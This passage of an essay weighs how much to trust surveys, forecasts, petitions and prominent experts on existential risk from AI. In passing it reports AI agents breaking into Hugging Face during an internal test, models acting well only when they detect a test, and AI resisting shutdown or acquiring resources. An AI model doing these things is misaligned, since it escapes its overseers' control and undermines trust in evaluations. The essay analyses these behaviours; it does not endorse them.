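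Support for slowing down was limited. Asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, roughly 35% of respondents chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. The question was not about a pause, and respondents answered it a few months after GPT-4's release. The answers still suggest that in 2023 most researchers who saw some risk of extinction did not conclude that AI should slow down.

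The results could also misrepresent the field, because 85% of those invited did not reply. Suppose 40% of respondents saw at least a 10% risk. The share among everyone invited would be 6% if no nonrespondents agreed, and 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but even a moderate difference between respondents and nonrespondents would change the result considerably.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is a much smaller survey, of 111 AI experts, that examines the reasons behind their opinions. They tended to see AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help an AI system achieve almost any goal.

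The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with ideas about catastrophic AI risk. Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worry, which would count in the arguments' favour. Or perhaps people who already worry are the ones who read about them. A survey taken at a single moment can't show which explanation is correct.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute compared subject experts with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting contests. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups had months to exchange arguments, with prizes for good ones, but the gap remained.

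Both the superforecasters and the subject experts badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse despite their forecasting records. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. When the institute later checked the questions that had come due, it found little or no relationship between people's accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk, so their accuracy on those questions is not a guide to whom to believe about that risk.

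The institute's newer panel, which began in 2025, follows 339 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy research. On average, they saw a 23% chance that by the end of 2030 AI would have advanced rapidly enough to outdo any human software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks. They expected much slower progress than the heads of the AI companies did. Since then, OpenAI's agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem and METR has found that AI research is accelerating, so the company heads' expectation of faster progress looks more plausible than it did.

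### Why a signature count has no denominator

A petition records only the people who said yes, whereas even an imperfect survey also records how many were asked and how many said no. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July employees' statement, had 1,386 signatures by 19 September. That would be 69% of the employees who seriously considered signing if there were 2,000 of them, but 14% if there were 10,000. Nobody has published the true number. Outsiders also can't tell whether an employee who didn't sign disagreed, feared annoying a manager, or never opened the email.

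Even a complete count would overstate the evidence if the people counted had influenced one another. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. The agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence, because they would have agreed whether he was right or wrong (a likelihood ratio of 1). Goldman also warns that a bias shared by a whole field makes agreement within it hard to evaluate.

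The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument does not hold in general. He accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but thinks Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. This objection has some merit. An engineer who adopts Hubinger's view after years of seeing him proved right is not a slavish follower, because she would have stopped listening if he had kept making mistakes. Her agreement is some evidence that he is reliable, though weaker evidence than if she had worked the problem out alone.

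AI developers' opinions are far from independent, even though they don't all come from one leader. Colleagues see the same internal results and spend time together. Many have read the same authors, including Yudkowsky, and moved between the same few companies, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Some of the funding also comes from the same people. Jaan Tallinn, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

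Statisticians have a formula for how much such overlap matters. Suppose n people each estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n<sub>effective</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

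The 1,386 signatures would count as 1,386 opinions if r were 0, but as only about 10 (1,386 / 139.5) if r were 0.1. A million signatures would also count as about 10 at that value of r, because the result can never exceed 1/r.

The value of 0.1 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. At 0.01 the statement would count as about 93 opinions, and at 0.5 as 2. A signature is also not a numerical estimate, so the formula is a rough guide. The relevant correlation is between people's mistakes. Employees who agree because they have all seen the same real danger may be right, but an outsider can't treat each of them as a fresh confirmation.

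Ten independent, well-informed opinions would be worth having. Developers' opinions count for less as evidence when they aren't independent. The same is true of sceptics who share an employer or repeat one another's arguments, and of the thousands of researchers in a survey who have read the same few papers.

### The experts who disagree

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to found his own company. He has argued for years that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and lack a model of the physical world that they could use to plan. He expects engineers to make more capable systems safe by building limits into the systems' objectives and improving those limits step by step, as they did with jet engines.

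Some of his predictions about language models have turned out to be wrong. In a podcast in January 2022, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a far more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn it. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots answered such questions correctly. Today's agents also plan and carry out long tasks that he would have considered beyond them.

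LeCun's argument about jet engines does not depend on those predictions. Engineers made flying safe partly by studying crashes, and Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would survive a superintelligence's first failure to study it. They need to show that there would be no smaller failures to learn from first. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence for LeCun's view, since it was a serious failure that everyone survived, and several companies changed their practices afterwards. It is also evidence against his view, because companies had not built adequate limits into a system they were already running.

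LeCun has an interest in the dispute. His company is developing an alternative to language models, and he will raise money more easily if investors think language models are a dead end. But he made the same argument when he worked at Meta, which was spending billions on them.

Ng, who opposed the 2023 moratorium, tested the fear of extinction that December by giving GPT-4 a pretend command for starting a nuclear war. He told it to reduce carbon emissions and suggested that people were the main cause of them. GPT-4 would not use the command, however he phrased the request. The experiment was a reasonable check on a chatbot of that time, but it can't show how a much more capable agent would behave over days of unsupervised work, and a model might behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Ng has also accused large companies of spreading fear of extinction to burden open models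 with regulation. His own interests are mixed. He invests in AI start-ups, which would benefit from lighter rules, but he also sits on the board of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that a new capability changes the world only after people turn it into products and reorganise their work around it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings, not just replace the steam engine. They expect hospitals, banks and other safety-critical organisations to adopt AI cautiously, which will give society time to adjust. They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can do little harm if people restrict what it can reach, and they think audits, monitoring and ordinary security can keep those restrictions in place.

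This fits what happened to Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Amodei's about code. The best reply is that a dangerous AI system might not need society to adopt it. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. AI companies also adopt their own products faster than anyone else does, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop their research from accelerating further over the next year.

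Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that METR measured well-specified tasks, where they would expect AI to do best, and that better security would have stopped the break-in. Many of the developers agree with them about the break-in. They disagree about whether such security would hold against much more capable AI, and no experiment on present models can settle that. As academics, Narayanan and Kapoor have no chips or models to sell, though they do have a book and a popular newsletter based on scepticism about AI's promoters.

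Huang's complaint that Hinton's estimate is unscientific applies equally to any confident claim that the risk is close to zero. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and argued that companies that want AI to be safe should develop it in the open. Openness would let outsiders check what they now have to take on trust, including the evidence Anthropic redacted, but it would also spread dangerous capabilities. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips used to train AI, so few people would lose more from a slowdown than he would.

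In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group's estimate had changed much. The two groups disagreed less about the next few years than about the rest of the century.

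They could name evidence that would change their minds. One of the most useful questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only a small part of the gap.
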